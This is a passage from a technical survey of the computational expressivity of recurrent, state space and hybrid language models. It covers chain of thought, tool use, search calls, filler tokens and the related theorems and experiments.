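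Their network can keep updating after the input has ended, whereas a recurrent language model updates only when it receives a token. In *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2023) therefore let the model write empty tokens between the symbols of its text. With exact fractions and any number of empty tokens, the model can assign the same probabilities to texts as a Turing machine that makes random choices. They treat this as an upper bound on what real recurrent models can do, because those models do a fixed amount of work per symbol.

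### What a fixed number of bits allows

A recurrent model with a B-bit state has at most 2^B configurations, so it is a finite automaton however many tokens it writes. Some papers report that recurrent networks are Turing complete, and others that they recognise only regular languages. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) explain in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that both results are correct because they assume different kinds of arithmetic. With any arithmetic that has finitely many values, the networks recognise only regular languages.

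Number format can matter even when the number of values is finite. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud examine state space models, such as Mamba, that update each number in the state separately by multiplying it by a non-negative factor and adding something. In floating-point arithmetic, such a model cannot count modulo an even number, so it cannot tell whether a long text contains an even number of 1s. A counter has to keep cycling, but on a long run of identical symbols, a number that follows a fixed rule of this kind can only rise or only fall until it stops changing, because neither the rule nor the rounding ever reverses the order of two values. With unsigned integers, the same design can count modulo any even number.

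A fixed-size state also limits how many different answers a model can give. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit causes errors on tasks whose answers become more varied as the problems get larger. For a share α between 0 and 1, the proof uses the smallest set of answers that covers at least that share of the problems of size n. If this set grows without limit as n increases, every model with a fixed-size state has an error rate of at least 1 − α once n is large enough, however long its chain of thought.

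The proof is a counting argument. If the model always picks the most probable token, its state when it starts to write the answer determines the whole answer, so it can give at most one answer per state. Suppose the state has 64 bits and the task is to add two random 25-digit numbers. The model can give at most 2^64 answers, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and no sum has a probability above about 1.1 × 10^−25. It can therefore add at most about two pairs in a million correctly. A longer version of the proof shows that picking tokens at random does not help.

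The theorem covers Mamba, older recurrent designs such as the LSTM, and transformers in which every layer attends only to a fixed-length window. It does not cover hybrid models, because their attention layers store more as the text gets longer. It also has little bearing on short answers, since real states have far more than 64 bits.

### A chain of thought adds time but not memory

Most proofs about transformers let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length n. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) made the same assumption for recurrent models in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*. The state in their models has a fixed number of entries, each with on the order of log n bits.

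Wen and colleagues proved that a chain of thought makes these models more powerful, assuming that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem in PSPACE, as most complexity theorists believe. They found a problem that the models can solve with polynomially many tokens but not without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the model can use its state as a tape of about log n cells. A Turing machine with such a short tape can still run for polynomially many steps before it repeats a configuration, and the extra tokens give the model time to carry out those steps.

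But the model's memory stays small however many tokens it writes, and this rules out some simple tasks. In associative recall, the model reads a list of tokens and then a query token, and has to write the token that followed the query token in the list. Wen and colleagues proved that no recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the input length n can do this for long lists, with any length of chain of thought. The same is true of finding the i-th token in a text and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. Transformers of fixed size, with about log n bits per number, can do all three without a chain of thought.

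The proof splits the work between two people, Alice and Bob. Suppose the text is 1,000 random bits and the question asks for bit 437. Alice runs the model on the text and sends Bob its state. Bob adds the question, lets the model write a chain of thought of any length, and reads the answer. He can then return to the state Alice sent and ask about another bit. If the model is always right, Bob can recover all 1,000 bits this way, so the state must hold at least 1,000 bits. The chain of thought doesn't lower this requirement, because Bob generates it from the state and the question without seeing the text.

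The order of the input matters here. If the question came first, the model could wait for bit 437 and remember only that.

Other tasks need just as much memory even though they don't require retrieving a particular item. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. The model reads the network as a list of connections.

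The proof that this takes about n bits of memory turns a string of bits into a network with n nodes. Two of the nodes are hubs, one for 0 and one for 1. Each of the other n − 2 nodes represents one bit and connects to the hub for its value. Alice knows the string and feeds these connections to the model. Bob then adds one more connection, between node k and node k + 1.

For the string 0101, nodes 1 and 3 connect to the hub for 0, and nodes 2 and 4 to the hub for 1. If Bob connects nodes 2 and 3, he joins the two groups into a tree. For the string 0110, nodes 2 and 3 share a hub, so the same connection creates a triangle and leaves the two groups separate. In general, if Bob connects nodes k and k + 1, the network is a tree exactly when bits k and k + 1 differ. Bob can try every k from the same state, so the state must record, for each of the n − 3 neighbouring pairs, whether the two bits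 differ.

A fixed-size transformer can solve the problem with a chain of thought about n tokens long. It starts at one node and follows the connections, turning back at dead ends and using attention to look up where to go next. Wen and colleagues also proved that recurrent models have no comparable advantage on any task. A transformer can imitate any of these recurrent models by writing about C + 1 tokens for each token the recurrent model writes, where C is the size of a circuit that computes one update.

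### Writing tokens while the input is still arriving

Language models usually read the whole prompt before they start their chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this an offline chain of thought and compares it with an online one, in which the model also writes tokens between input tokens. For some tasks, state space models need much less memory with an online chain.

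Their main example is function composition. The input is a number a between 1 and N, followed by K tables of N values, one for each function. The model has to look up a in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on. For example, if a = 2 and the tables are (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 1, 3), the first lookup gives 1 and the second gives 2.

A person could do this in one pass with very little memory by tracking the current result and the position in the table. A state space model without extra tokens has trouble because information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down. The result of the first lookup appears in a higher layer than the starting number, so the second lookup must happen in an even higher layer. With K + 1 layers, storing one number of about log N bits per layer is enough. With too few layers, the model has to store much more about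 each table because it has not yet computed which entry it will need.

Zubić and colleagues proved how much more. If a model with L layers and a state of d numbers per layer, with p bits each, composes L + 3 functions and is right at least two thirds of the time, then

d² · p ≥ C · N/L³

for some constant C. The proof gives each table to a different person. Once a layer's inputs are known, a whole table changes that layer's state from h to Ah + b, where A is a d × d matrix and b is a list of d numbers. Each person can therefore summarise their table for one layer in d² + d numbers and send the summary to everyone further along. After L rounds, the last person knows the model's output. A known theorem about following pointers between two parties says how much they must communicate, and this gives the bound.

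An offline chain of thought does not change the bound, because the last person knows the final state of every layer and can work out all later tokens without further messages. With an online chain, one layer and about log N bits of memory are enough for any number of functions. The model writes one extra token after each input token, which returns its latest result to the bottom of the network before the next table entry arrives.

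The bound is weak for realistic sizes. With ten layers and tables of a million entries, N/L³ is only 1,000, so eight 16-bit numbers in each layer would satisfy the bound, ignoring the constant. The online construction also uses lists of numbers as tokens, rather than words from a vocabulary, and doubles the number of updates. An offline chain can still be useful in other cases, since Wen and colleagues' models gain power from one.

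Zubić and colleagues also showed that an online chain gives a state space model the same power as any deterministic algorithm that reads its input once and has about the same amount of memory. The model's power then depends only on the total number of bits in its state, whereas without extra tokens it also depends on how the model divides those bits among the numbers in the state. For example, a model can count modulo 8 with a single 3-bit number by adding 1 each time, but it cannot do so with three 1-bit numbers if its updates have the form Ah + b.

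An online chain does not help with associative recall or with recognising trees, because an algorithm that reads its input only once still has to store what it may need later. In the proofs by Wen and colleagues, Alice could write extra tokens as she reads the input, but Bob would still receive only the state.

### Search calls or a single attention layer

Wen and colleagues removed the limit by letting the model look things up in its own text. The model writes a search query between two special markers, and a program outside the network finds the first match in the earlier text and appends it.

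A search tool that takes a token and returns whatever follows it is not enough, even though it solves associative recall. Suppose every second token of a text is the same symbol, #, and the model has to find the i-th token. A search for any other token returns #, and a search for # returns the same token every time. The tool provides almost no information about the text, so the original proof still applies.

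Wen and colleagues therefore allow regular expressions, search patterns that can describe positions and context, such as "the item after the first 436 items". A recurrent model with about log n bits of memory can then simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine using a chain of polynomial length, so recurrent models can solve every problem in P. The model keeps the machine's state and head position in its own state. Each time the tape changes, it writes the new symbol into the text, with the cell's number both before and after it. To read a cell, it searches for the latest record with that number.

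Adding one transformer layer on top of the recurrent network has the same effect, because attention can look up the records without a separate search program. But the transformer layer has to store keys and values for the whole text.

To test these ideas, Wen and colleagues trained small models from scratch to recognise trees. They used Mamba, a transformer with Meta's LLaMA architecture, and a hybrid of Mamba and one transformer layer.

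| Part of the experiment | What they used |
|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.5, 1 and 2 million parameters |
| Network sizes | 16, 32 and 64 nodes, built with two hubs as in the proof |
| Types of response | the answer alone; a chain of thought that walks through the network; a chain with search queries and their results |
| Training data | at least 1 million examples per model |
| Test data | 5,000 networks; a missing answer counted as half right |

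Neither Mamba nor the transformer learned the task without a chain of thought. Both improved with one, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the networks got larger, and the transformer always did better. All models were almost perfect with search queries. The hybrid did about as well as the transformer.

The ranking fits the theory, but the theory does not explain why Mamba failed on networks this small. A network of 64 nodes built in this way has 63 connections. Each connection is a pair of six-bit node numbers, so the complete list takes 63 · 12 = 756 bits, which would fit into 24 numbers of 32 bits. Mamba's state is much larger. The trained models apparently failed at sizes far below the limit in the proof, perhaps because they did not learn to store the list efficiently.

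A test with ordinary text gave a similar ranking. Wen and colleagues used questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, with a Mamba model and a hybrid, both about the same size and trained by other researchers to imitate Phi-1.5. They chose 350 questions that all three models could answer from the two relevant paragraphs alone, then mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs in random order. All three models got worse, Mamba by the most. The hybrid, which had only four attention layers, did much better than Mamba. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the extra text made little difference to any of the models. Mamba therefore did worse because it had to recall facts it had read some time before, not because the text was longer.

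### Tools with their own memory

A search tool works because it has access to a text that keeps growing. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a tool with a fixed amount of memory adds almost nothing. If the tool has M possible settings, a larger recurrent model can replace it by storing its setting in the model's own state, which takes at most about log₂ M extra bits. For example, a notepad with room for 1,000 bits can be replaced by about 1,000 bits of extra state, and the model with the notepad is still a finite automaton.

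The proof requires the tool to read the input one symbol at a time, like a finite automaton, and to have a fixed list of commands and replies. Otherwise, a tool with a single bit of memory could start with that bit set to the answer to a question that no Turing machine can decide, such as whether the program in the input ever halts.

Giving a recurrent model a tool with an unlimited tape is enough for Turing completeness, even if the tool can only read the current cell, write to it, and move one cell left or right. For each step of a Turing machine, the model reads a symbol, looks up the rule, writes the new symbol and moves the head. It has to store only the machine's state, the last symbol it read and which of these actions comes next. For the increment machine, with three states, three symbols and four kinds of action (reading, writing, moving and printing the result), there are at most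 36 combinations, which fit into six bits. The markers for the ends of the tape and the output would add a little.

To check whether two strings of n bits are equal, a recurrent model without a tool needs at least 2^n configurations, one for each possible first string. With the tape, one model of fixed size can compare strings of any length.

Zubić and colleagues also built a one-layer state space model that does this exactly. Each configuration has its own entry in the state, which is 1 if the model is in that configuration and 0 otherwise. Each reply from the tool selects a matrix of 0s and 1s that moves the 1 to the entry for the next configuration. These matrices mix different entries of the state, whereas Mamba updates each entry separately, so the construction does not apply to Mamba as it stands. The proof sets no limit on the number of tool calls, and it counts only the memory inside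 the model, not the memory needed to store the tape.

Malach and colleagues had already proved in 2025 that a model can learn to use such a tape. For any function that a Turing machine can compute, they construct training examples that record every step of the machine as a series of tool calls. From these examples, a simple learning procedure finds a fixed-size recurrent model that works on inputs of any length, apart from a small chance of error. The machine has only finitely many pairs of state and symbol, so large enough training problems include almost every rule the model will need. The procedure memorises the rules by matching strings, which is much simpler than how people train real networks.

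The model has to be able to call the tool repeatedly. If it can make only one call before answering, the counting argument still applies, because the model's state has to hold everything it will write. Even a tool that returned the correct answer would not help if the answer was too long to fit in the state.

They then trained real networks in the usual way. In the addition task, the tool controls pointers that read the text, including the model's own notes, and move one token at a time. The model moves one pointer to the last digit of each number, adds the two digits and the carry, writes the result as a note and moves both pointers left. It repeats this until it has used all the digits, then goes back through its notes to write the sum in the right order.

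Mamba and an LSTM, trained to add numbers of up to five digits with repeated tool calls, added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without a mistake. To count as correct, a model had to reproduce every step as well as the final answer. Models with no tool or only a single tool call generalized little beyond the lengths they had trained on. Transformers trained with the same tool also failed on longer numbers.

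The table shows results for other tasks. Each entry gives the largest problem size at which the model's accuracy was above about 5 per cent, along with its accuracy at that size.

| Task | Largest training problem | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 500 digits, 100% | 20 digits, 79% |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 100 digits, 100% | 14 digits, 12% |
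| Evaluating a network of "and" and "or" operations | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes, 98% | 1,000 nodes, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 5% |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 8 disks | 12 disks, 49% | 8 disks, 100% | 8 disks, 100% |

The Tower of Hanoi is harder to extend because the solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, from 255 moves for eight disks to 4,095 for twelve. Mamba's result on this task is also the best of ten training runs.

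These results are strong evidence that a fixed-size state is enough to run a long procedure when the data is stored elsewhere. However, a program had written out every step of the training examples, so the models did not have to discover the procedure. The transformers' failures reflect their training on only short problems, not a limit on what they can express. Transformers often do badly on texts longer than any they saw in training.

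In a more realistic test, the models had to repair Python programs spread over several files. The main file defined a variable that a function in another file used, but the functions in between did not pass it on. Malach and colleagues fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia on about 100,000 recorded repairs from each of three coding agents, using programs of up to 16 functions. The first agent printed all the files and then wrote all the changes at once. The second repeatedly ran the program and fixed up to three files at a time. The third was an existing language model for software repair that used terminal commands.

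On small programs, Pythia did better than Mamba when both had learned from the language model, with a success rate above 90 per cent. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba was clearly more accurate if it had learned from either of the step-by-step agents. When it had learned to read everything before writing all the changes, it failed on large programs, as expected from the theorem about single tool calls.

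## How many tokens an ordinary algorithm takes

Translating an ordinary program into a Turing machine can make it much slower. Textbook running times, such as about n log n steps to sort n items, assume a computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. A Turing machine's head moves at most one cell per step. Once a program has used t cells, a single access can take about t moves, so t steps of the program can take about t² steps of a Turing machine. At one token per step, the chain of thought would also have about t² tokens.

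Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, analysed computers whose instructions take longer on longer numbers. A Turing machine can simulate t units of such a computer's time in about t² steps. Kasai later showed that no general translation improves on this quadratic slowdown for on-line machines, which produce each part of the output before reading the next part of the input.

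### A list of addresses and values

In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this overhead by simulating the ordinary program directly. They simulate the Word RAM, an idealised computer whose memory consists of w-bit words. Each word has about log(n + t) bits, just long enough to number every word that a run of t steps on an input of length n could use. In one step, the computer can read or write any word, or add, compare or multiply two words.

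Each time the program changes a cell, the transformer appends a block of tokens: a marker, a separator, the w bits of the address, another separator and the w bits of the new value. A cell's current content is the value in the latest block that contains the cell's address. The program counter, which holds the number of the next instruction, also has an address, so the transformer records changes to it in the same way. An instruction that changes K cells takes K(2w + 3) + 1 tokens, the last of which marks the end of the instruction.

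Suppose words have 4 bits and the next instruction adds 1 to cell 3. An earlier block in the text sets cell 3 to 5, and a later block sets it to 7. The transformer executes the instruction as follows.

1. It looks up cell 0, the program counter, to find out which instruction comes next.
2. It looks up cell 3. One attention step finds the latest block with that address, and another collects the bits of the value, 7.
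3. A feed-forward network computes the new value, 8, and the new program counter.
4. The model writes a block for cell 3, a block for cell 0 and the end marker, which makes 23 tokens.

The transformer needs a separate pass for each of the 23 tokens, and during most of these passes the block is only partly written. Looking up cell 3 again at that point could return a mixture of old and new bits. Each later pass therefore copies the next bit from the result the transformer computed at the previous end marker.

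The transformer can add and compare numbers in a single pass. Multiplication, division and remainders need deeper circuits than one pass allows, so it does them by the long method taught at school. Multiplication takes one round for each of the w bits in one of the numbers, and each round stores the partial product in memory. With 14-bit words, an addition that changes two cells takes 63 tokens. A round of multiplication changes three cells and takes 94 tokens, so all 14 rounds take about 1,300 tokens. The overhead per instruction is of order w without multiplication and w² with it.

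A chain of thought that writes out a new w-bit word at every step needs on the order of w tokens per step. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^k texts of k tokens, so they can represent all 2^w possible words only if k is at least w/log₂ V. Since V is fixed and w grows with the problem, this minimum grows in proportion to w. The growth may not show up in problems of moderate size if the vocabulary is large, since any 14-bit word fits into one token when there are 100,000 to choose from. The argument does not settle whether a transformer could reach the same answer without writing out every word.

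### Sorting 1,000 items

Sorting 1,000 items takes about 1,000 · log₂ 1,000, or 10⁴, steps on a Word RAM. Numbering n + t = 11,000 cells takes 14 bits. With all constants set to one, the direct simulation needs

10⁴ · 14 = 1.4 × 10⁵ tokens,

while the general translation into a Turing machine needs (10⁴)² = 10⁸, about 700 times as many.

The actual constants are larger than one. At 63 tokens per instruction, 10⁴ instructions take 630,000 tokens. A comparison followed by a swap takes several instructions. If it takes ten, the program runs for 10⁵ steps with 17-bit words, and the total rises to about 7.5 million tokens.

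The figure of 10⁸ is a worst case too. A sorting program uses only about n cells, so the head never moves very far, and Li, Svete and colleagues put the translation at up to n² log n steps, or 10⁷ here. A program designed for tapes can take far fewer steps. Merge sort reads its lists from front to back, so a Turing machine with several tapes can sort in about n · w · log n steps, which again comes to 1.4 × 10⁵. The direct simulation therefore saves little on a well-chosen sorting method, but much more on programs that jump around in memory, such as one that follows links through a large network. It also doesn't require anyone to redesign the algorithm first.

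### Wider transformers, continuous vectors and hybrid models

The transformer described so far stores each word as w separate bits. It collects them from the text with w attention heads, one per bit, and each head needs a vector of about w entries to find its position. This makes about w² entries in total, or 196 for 14-bit words with constants set to one, while real models have thousands. But longer inputs need a wider network with more weights, so the result is about a family of networks rather than a single one.

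The lookup also requires hard attention that picks the last of several equally good matches. Adding a bonus for later positions cannot do this at fixed precision, because the bonus would have to rise by a fixed amount per position. In a long text, it would outweigh the address match, which adds only about log n to the score.

A network of fixed width cannot store the w bits of a word separately. It can hold the word as a layer-norm hash, the code of four numbers from Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, but then it has to convert between the hash and the bits in the text. To write 6 in binary, it must repeatedly take off the last bit and halve what is left: 6 gives 0 and leaves 3, 3 gives 1 and leaves 1, and 1 gives 1 and leaves 0. Attention can do one halving per pass, but the next pass needs the number that is left, and the token just written contains only one bit. Starting again from the original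 number on each pass would not work for long words, because the k-th bit takes k halvings and the network has a fixed number of layers.

Li, Svete and colleagues found two ways to pass the number on. In a continuous chain of thought, the model outputs a vector along with each token, and this vector can carry the hash. In a hybrid model, one recurrent layer can keep the number in its state and update it after each bit. Both methods also work when the model reads the bits from last to first. For the number 6, the model halves its running value and adds the next bit at each step, which gives 0, 1 and 1.5. Doubling the final value twice gives 6.

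Once the numbers are in the text as bits, the model carries out the instruction by simulating a small Turing machine. Using a tape doesn't slow this down much, because the head moves across only a few words rather than the whole memory.

| Setting | Width | Bits per number | Same weights for all lengths | Tokens per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider transformer | w² | fixed | no | w, or w² with multiplication |
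| Continuous chain of thought | fixed | log n | yes | w, or w² with multiplication |
| Hybrid model | fixed | log n | yes | w, or w² with multiplication |

It is an open question whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width can match this with tokens alone. Li and Wang's constant-size transformers do not resolve it, because they simulate Turing machines and can need several tokens per step. The two fixed-width constructions also need high precision because they use the hash. With 32-bit numbers, their lookups would fail well before the end of a list of 1,000 items. The work is theoretical, so it gives no evidence that training would find any of these simulations.

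### Tasks on which hybrid models need fewer tokens

A recurrent layer can also make a chain of thought unnecessary. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, studied models that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose state is a matrix of stored associations. Each new token can overwrite part of the matrix. The open 48-layer model Qwen3-Next alternates runs of Gated DeltaNet layers with attention.

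In Steifer's task, the model reads n bits and then an index j, and must add the j-th bit to the parity of the whole string, modulo 2. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and the index 2, the parity is 1 and the second bit is 0, so the answer is 1. A hybrid with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer immediately. The DeltaNet layer tracks the parity as the bits arrive, one attention layer finds the index, and the other fetches the bit.

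Neither kind of layer can do this efficiently by itself. The index comes last, as in Wen and colleagues' recall task, so without attention the state must hold at least n − 1 bits, however many tokens the model writes afterwards. The bound is n − 1 rather than n because two different strings can give matching answers for every index.

Without recurrence, the model needs a chain of thought to compute the parity, and Steifer proved that the chain's length must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The proof builds a circuit that checks every possible chain in parallel, then applies Johan Håstad's 1986 theorem that a circuit of depth d without majority gates needs about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute parity. If the chain were too short, the circuit would be smaller than the theorem allows. The power of n shrinks quickly with depth. For a circuit of depth 21 it is 1/20, so the proven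 minimum for a million bits is only about two tokens, ignoring constants. The best known method, writing down the running parity, takes n tokens, which is far above the proven minimum for deep networks.

Neither lower bound relies on an unproven conjecture, but both assume that each number is stored in a fixed number of bits. The hybrid's vectors also have to grow with log n, so a separate network handles each input length.

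Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Olmo Hybrid* for models with about log n bits per number. Their task, state-based recall, resembles a step in running a computer program. The input is a list of n bits, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and n instructions that swap the values of two variables. The model must output the bit that the first variable points to after all the swaps. A hybrid model can track the swaps with recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. The layers can also come in the other order, with attention looking up all five bits before the recurrent layers track them. A purely recurrent model does not have enough memory for long lists. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that answers without writing extra tokens cannot follow the swaps.

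The hybrid can track the swaps only if its recurrent layers allow a particular kind of update. For two stored numbers, the original DeltaNet update can apply the first matrix below, while the version in Olmo Hybrid can also apply the second:

½ · (1 1; 1 1) and (0 1; 1 0),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first turns the pair (5, 9) into (7, 7), which destroys the information about which number was where. The second turns it into (9, 5). Mathematically, the second matrix has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that it reverses the direction of some vectors. Steifer's construction does without negative eigenvalues by spending two tokens on each bit and exploiting the way numbers round.

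Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1 if its input ends with polynomially many blank tokens. One such problem is working out whether a formula built from "and" and "or" is true. Transformers with the same blank tokens can solve only the problems in TC0.

Experiments tested the theory on small models trained to predict the last token of short programs. On state-based recall, the hybrid stayed almost perfect at all tested lengths, up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the transformer and the recurrent model both got worse as the length grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy at the longest length was 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On plain recall, removing the negative eigenvalues made no difference to the hybrid, and the recurrent model reached only 68 per cent on lists of 128 bits even with them.

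The evidence from a full-sized model is less direct. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and three DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It matched the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on a broad multiple-choice exam after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens. But after the main phase of training it scored slightly lower on programming, 17.1 against 19.6, although running programs was the motivating example for the theory. After further training it scored higher, 32.9 against 32.1. These scores do not show that the gain in efficiency comes from the ability to track swaps.

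Recurrent layers cannot always replace attention. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, studied a chain of L table lookups in which the tables appear in the reverse of the order needed. A transformer with L + 1 attention layers can do this in a single pass, but a hybrid with L − 1 attention layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each of them, unless the model gets larger as the prompt gets longer. For L = 2, the hybrid has one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers.

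The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For L = 2, it requires the number of heads times the entries per head times the bits per entry to be at most n^(1/1024), where n is the prompt length in tokens. With 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per entry, the prompt would need more than 10^4900 tokens. The theorem also covers only a single pass, and an earlier theorem shows that one attention layer with a chain of thought can solve the same task.

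For two lookups, *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gives a bound with a much larger exponent. The size of a hybrid with one attention layer must grow at least as fast as √n, compared with n log n for one attention layer without recurrence. The recurrent layers may therefore help, though nobody knows whether a size of √n is enough.

### One neuron and many more tokens

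The single neuron that Magen and colleagues studied needs far more tokens than a transformer. It has one weight for each distance back in the text. To simulate a circuit, it writes each gate's value at a chosen step. If it writes one gate's value at step 1 and uses it to compute another's at step 5, the weight for distance four must equal the weight of the connection between those gates. If another connected pair of gates were also four steps apart, the same weight would have to serve both connections.

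The solution is to choose steps that form a Sidon set, meaning that no two pairs of steps are the same distance apart. For four gates, steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 work, because their differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. At steps 3, 4 and 6, the neuron writes 0. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán showed in 1941 how to find such a set for s gates within about s² steps.

For a circuit with n inputs and s gates, the neuron writes about s² tokens and needs about ns + s² weights, regardless of the circuit's depth. An earlier single-neuron construction needed about n · s^L tokens, and about as many weights, for a circuit of depth L. For 100 gates in 10 layers, the number of tokens falls from about n · 10²⁰ to about 10⁴.

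Ignoring logarithmic factors, the neuron takes about t² tokens and nt + t² weights to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. For 10,000 steps, that is about 100 million tokens. With attention, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer needs only 10,000 tokens, and its number of weights does not depend on the length of the run.

The neuron cannot do better than order s² if it has to write the value of every gate and use each value directly, with the weight of the original connection. Consider a circuit whose gates form a single line, with a different weight on each connection. The gaps between successive gates must then all be different, so together they take at least

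1 + 2 + … + (s − 1) = s(s − 1)/2 steps,

which is 499,500 for 1,000 gates. The number of weights also matches the number of connections in the densest circuits, although this does not rule out a more compact encoding. Some circuits need fewer tokens: an earlier construction for circuits of depth two uses only about s. Magen and colleagues leave open whether a less direct method could beat s² for circuits in general, and whether a slightly richer network could simulate them all with about s tokens.

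## Extra outputs that are not words: filler tokens, continuous vectors and loops

A model can do extra computation before its answer without writing a chain of thought in words. It can process meaningless filler tokens such as a row of dots, feed a list of numbers back into itself in place of a token, or run the same layers several times before each output. These methods differ in what returns from the top of the network to the bottom, and in whether they add positions to the sequence, which provide both memory and room for parallel computation.

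| Extra output | What returns to the bottom layer | More sequential steps | New positions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written token | one entry from the vocabulary | yes | yes |
| Filler token | nothing | no | yes |
| Continuous vector | a list of numbers | yes | yes |
| Loop | the vectors at the positions it runs on | yes | no |

### Filler tokens add room but no steps

Filler tokens don't depend on what the model computes, so the model can process them all in one pass. A result at one filler token can reach a later one only through attention, which moves it up one layer each time. The number of layers therefore still limits the number of sequential steps, however many filler tokens there are.

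For the same reason, a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens still cannot solve problems outside TC0. The filler tokens enlarge the circuit that simulates the transformer, but its size stays polynomial and its depth stays constant. For example, if the circuit has m³ gates for a text of m tokens, adding n² filler tokens to n input tokens raises the gate count from n³ to about n⁶.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved the converse, that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0. Their proof uses a 1990 theorem by Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing, which describes TC0 by logical formulas about positions in a text, built with "there is", "for all" and "for most". For a formula with k variables and a text with n positions, the transformer gets n^k filler tokens, one for each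 way of assigning positions to the variables.

For example, a network can use filler dots to decide whether two different positions in the text aba hold the same letter. The formula has two variables, i and j, so there are nine dots, one for each pair (i, j). The network checks one pair at each dot and finds matches at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Attention then averages over the three dots with the same i, which gives 1/3, 0 and 1/3 for i = 1, 2 and 3. An average above 1/6 means that at least one j matches, so the network replaces these values with 1, 0 and 1. Averaging those over i gives 2/3, so the answer is yes. A more deeply nested formula needs more layers, but only the number of dots grows with the input length. Three variables and 1,000 input tokens require a billion dots.

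London and Kanade reached a similar result in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* by laying out a circuit along the text, with one pause token for each gate and one for each wire. The position encoding stores the wiring. Two transformer layers compute one layer of the circuit. Attention first copies each gate's value to the wires that leave it, then adds up the incoming values at the next gates. These transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0 with about log n bits per number, and exactly those in AC0 with a fixed number of bits.

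The fixed-precision result shows, without any unproved assumption, that filler tokens are less powerful than written ones. Parity lies outside AC0, so no polynomial number of pause tokens is enough to compute it, but Li, Liu and colleagues' circuit construction computes it with about n written tokens. Pause tokens still help at fixed precision. Circuits of size n^k, for some fixed k, can simulate transformers without pause tokens, but some functions in AC0 need larger circuits, so transformers need pause tokens to compute them. London and Kanade could not prove a similar gain at logarithmic precision because the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too weak.

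### Training a network to use the dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on a task chosen to suit filler tokens. The task is to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains three whose digits sum to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The network can add one pair of strings at each filler dot and then, in the next layer, check whether a third string completes the sum.

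The network had four layers and 34 million parameters, and was trained on ten million examples. Half had dots before the answer, and the other half had a written chain of thought that listed the sums of pairs. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the network was right every time when it used dots. Networks trained to answer immediately reached 66 per cent, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the data. On lists of six strings, networks learned the task with or without dots, so the dots mattered only when there were enough pairs to check.

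This success depended heavily on the written half of the training data. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks without dots. The same was true in eight of nine runs when the written examples had later steps that depended on earlier results. Human reasoning usually has that form, so ordinary text may teach a model little about using filler. In earlier tests, filler did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

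London and Kanade found something similar for parity. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of up to 300 bits, with one pause token per bit. During training, the label at pause token j was 1 if the string contained at least j 1s and 0 otherwise. Alternately adding and subtracting these labels gives the parity. For example, a string with three 1s gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, because only the last position could attend to the whole input. Letting every position attend to the whole input instead kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens did even better. When only the final answer was labelled, no version did better than chance.

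### Filler tokens in models of 2025 and 2026

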